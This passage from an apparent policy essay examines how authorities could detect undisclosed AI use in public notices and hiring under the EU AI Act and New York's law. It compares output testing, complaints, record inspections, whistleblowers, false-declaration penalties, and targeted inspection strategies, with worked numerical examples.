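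| A model wrote it, and an official checked it carefully and approved it unchanged | No, if the ministry takes editorial responsibility |
| A model wrote it, and an official skimmed and approved it | Yes |
| An official approved a draft, and a model then rewrote it substantially | Yes |

A perfect AI-text detector could separate human-written notices from machine-written ones, but it could not tell whether officials had properly reviewed a machine-written notice. Suppose ministries publish 1,000 machine-written notices without labels, and officials have properly reviewed 900 of them. The detector would correctly flag all 1,000 as machine-written, but only the 100 unreviewed notices, or 10%, would be breaches.

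An obvious error, such as an invented law, would be some evidence of poor review, but careful reviewers also miss mistakes. The publisher's version history would be far more useful, because an inspector could compare the approved version with the published one to find late changes, and check what the reviewer opened and corrected.

Another part of Article 50 may make the machine's involvement easier to establish, because it requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. According to DAC Beachcroft, this duty began on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August 2026. A surviving mark would show that a model had produced or altered the text, but no mark can show whether a person reviewed it. Marks stored in a file's metadata can also disappear when someone copies the text into another document.

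### Notice and explanation for high-risk decisions

The AI Act's rules on "high-risk" systems cover many systems used in hiring, public benefits, credit and migration. An organisation that uses one to make or assist with decisions about people must tell them so. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

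These disclosure duties can apply even when a person makes the final decision, unlike EU data protection law's restrictions on solely automated decisions. If a recruiter rejects someone partly because of a high-risk system's score, the duty to disclose the system's use still applies.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the amendment postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to hiring, benefits and migration, and the second to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The right to an explanation will probably have little practical effect until the rules begin, because it covers only systems classed as high-risk.

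Under the EU rules, too, a company can classify its own system as exempt. A system used for a listed purpose may not count as high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for example because it only performs a preparatory task. The provider of a program that summarises visa files might argue that the program only prepares the files for an officer, even though a wrong summary can lead to a refusal.

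The EU at least requires a record of this judgement. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, explains that providers who class such a system as not high-risk must still register it in an EU database. EDRi objects that the amendment reduced the information they must enter. The criticism is fair, since a researcher needs enough detail to connect an entry with the offices that use the system. Even a short entry is better than New York's arrangement, where an employer can exempt its tool without any public record.

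### Ways to find undisclosed use

Output testing is the easiest way to search a large number of decisions. An authority can run a detector on published text or look for sudden changes in outcomes without asking the organisation for anything. It will usually need further evidence, because these tests are sometimes wrong and cannot show whether an exemption applies. In hiring, there may be almost no output to test. A rejection that arrives two minutes after an application submitted at 3 a.m. suggests that software sent it. But the software may only have filtered out applicants without a driving licence, and New York's law does not cover such a simple filter.

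Complaints take few of an authority's resources and can reveal harm that no statistical test would find, such as a refusal based on an invented job. They work best when people know that a machine took part, so they are a weak way to find organisations that hide it, as New York's two complaints show. Outreach and a simpler form would help, especially if candidates could report a suspected tool without naming it. However, the authority would then need to investigate many mistaken suspicions.

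Records give much better evidence. Invoices and contracts can show that an employer bought a scoring tool, and a vendor's customer list can identify hundreds of employers at once. Logs can show whether recruiters opened the scores and how closely their choices followed them. DCWP could subpoena these records, although vendors outside the city may resist.

But inspection is expensive. Inspectors need technical staff, and employers will worry about trade secrets and applicants' private information. Purchasing records also omit free tools and those built into other software. An officer who pastes a file into a free chatbot on a personal phone may leave no trace in the employer's accounts or logs. Organisations may keep fewer logs if they know inspectors will ask for them, so a duty to preserve records has to precede inspections.

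Whistleblowers can point inspectors to records they would not have known to request. Former Cigna doctors and internal documents revealed how the company handled denials, which its letters to patients had not explained. But whistleblowers may lose their jobs, and in a small office the employer can easily guess who spoke. An authority also cannot plan when people will come forward, and their reports are not a representative sample because they are more likely to come from workplaces with bitter disputes. EU law now protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, which reduces the risks to them but does not remove them.

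Penalties for false declarations would address null compliance most directly. New York could require every employer in the city to declare whether it uses software to score candidates, including those that consider their tools exempt. A missing declaration would then be a visible breach, and an employer that secretly uses a tool would have to lie. Some employers that interpret the rules generously would probably not sign a false statement.

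The declaration would have to ask about facts, such as the product's name and whether anyone sees its scores. If it asked only whether the tool "substantially assists" decisions, employers could answer no under the same interpretation they use now. Thousands of small employers without such software would have to fill in a form. Some might declare AI use just to be safe, and applicants would learn less from the notices if nearly every employer issued one.

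A penalty also deters employers only if somebody checks their declarations. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for a year of violations in New York at $547,500, or $1,500 a day. If an employer has a 1% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most $5,475. RiskTemplate estimates that a bias audit costs $10,000 to $75,000 or more, so an employer that cared only about these costs would skip it. Even at the maximum fine, the chance of being caught would have to reach about 2% to justify a $10,000 audit and about 14% to justify a $75,000 one.

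The EU can impose larger fines. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover for breaking the labelling rules, and up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or misleading information. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act over its verification badges, advertising archive and treatment of researchers, not over its declarations about automation. To punish a false declaration of that kind, the Commission would need evidence of how X's moderators worked.

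Authorities can find more violations with the same number of inspections by choosing targets with evidence that is easier to collect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employers secretly use a covered tool, and an authority can thoroughly inspect 50 employers. Inspecting 50 at random would find about five of the 100. If an output test flags 60% of the secret users and 10% of the others, it flags 150 employers, 60 of them correctly. Inspecting 50 of those 150 would find about 20 secret users.

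But an authority that inspected only flagged employers would never find the 40 secret users that the test misses, and employers would soon learn to avoid whatever triggers it. Inspecting 40 flagged employers and 10 chosen at random from all 1,000 would find about 17 secret users, three fewer than inspecting only flagged employers. Over several years, the random inspections would also show roughly how many employers use undisclosed tools, which New York still does not know.
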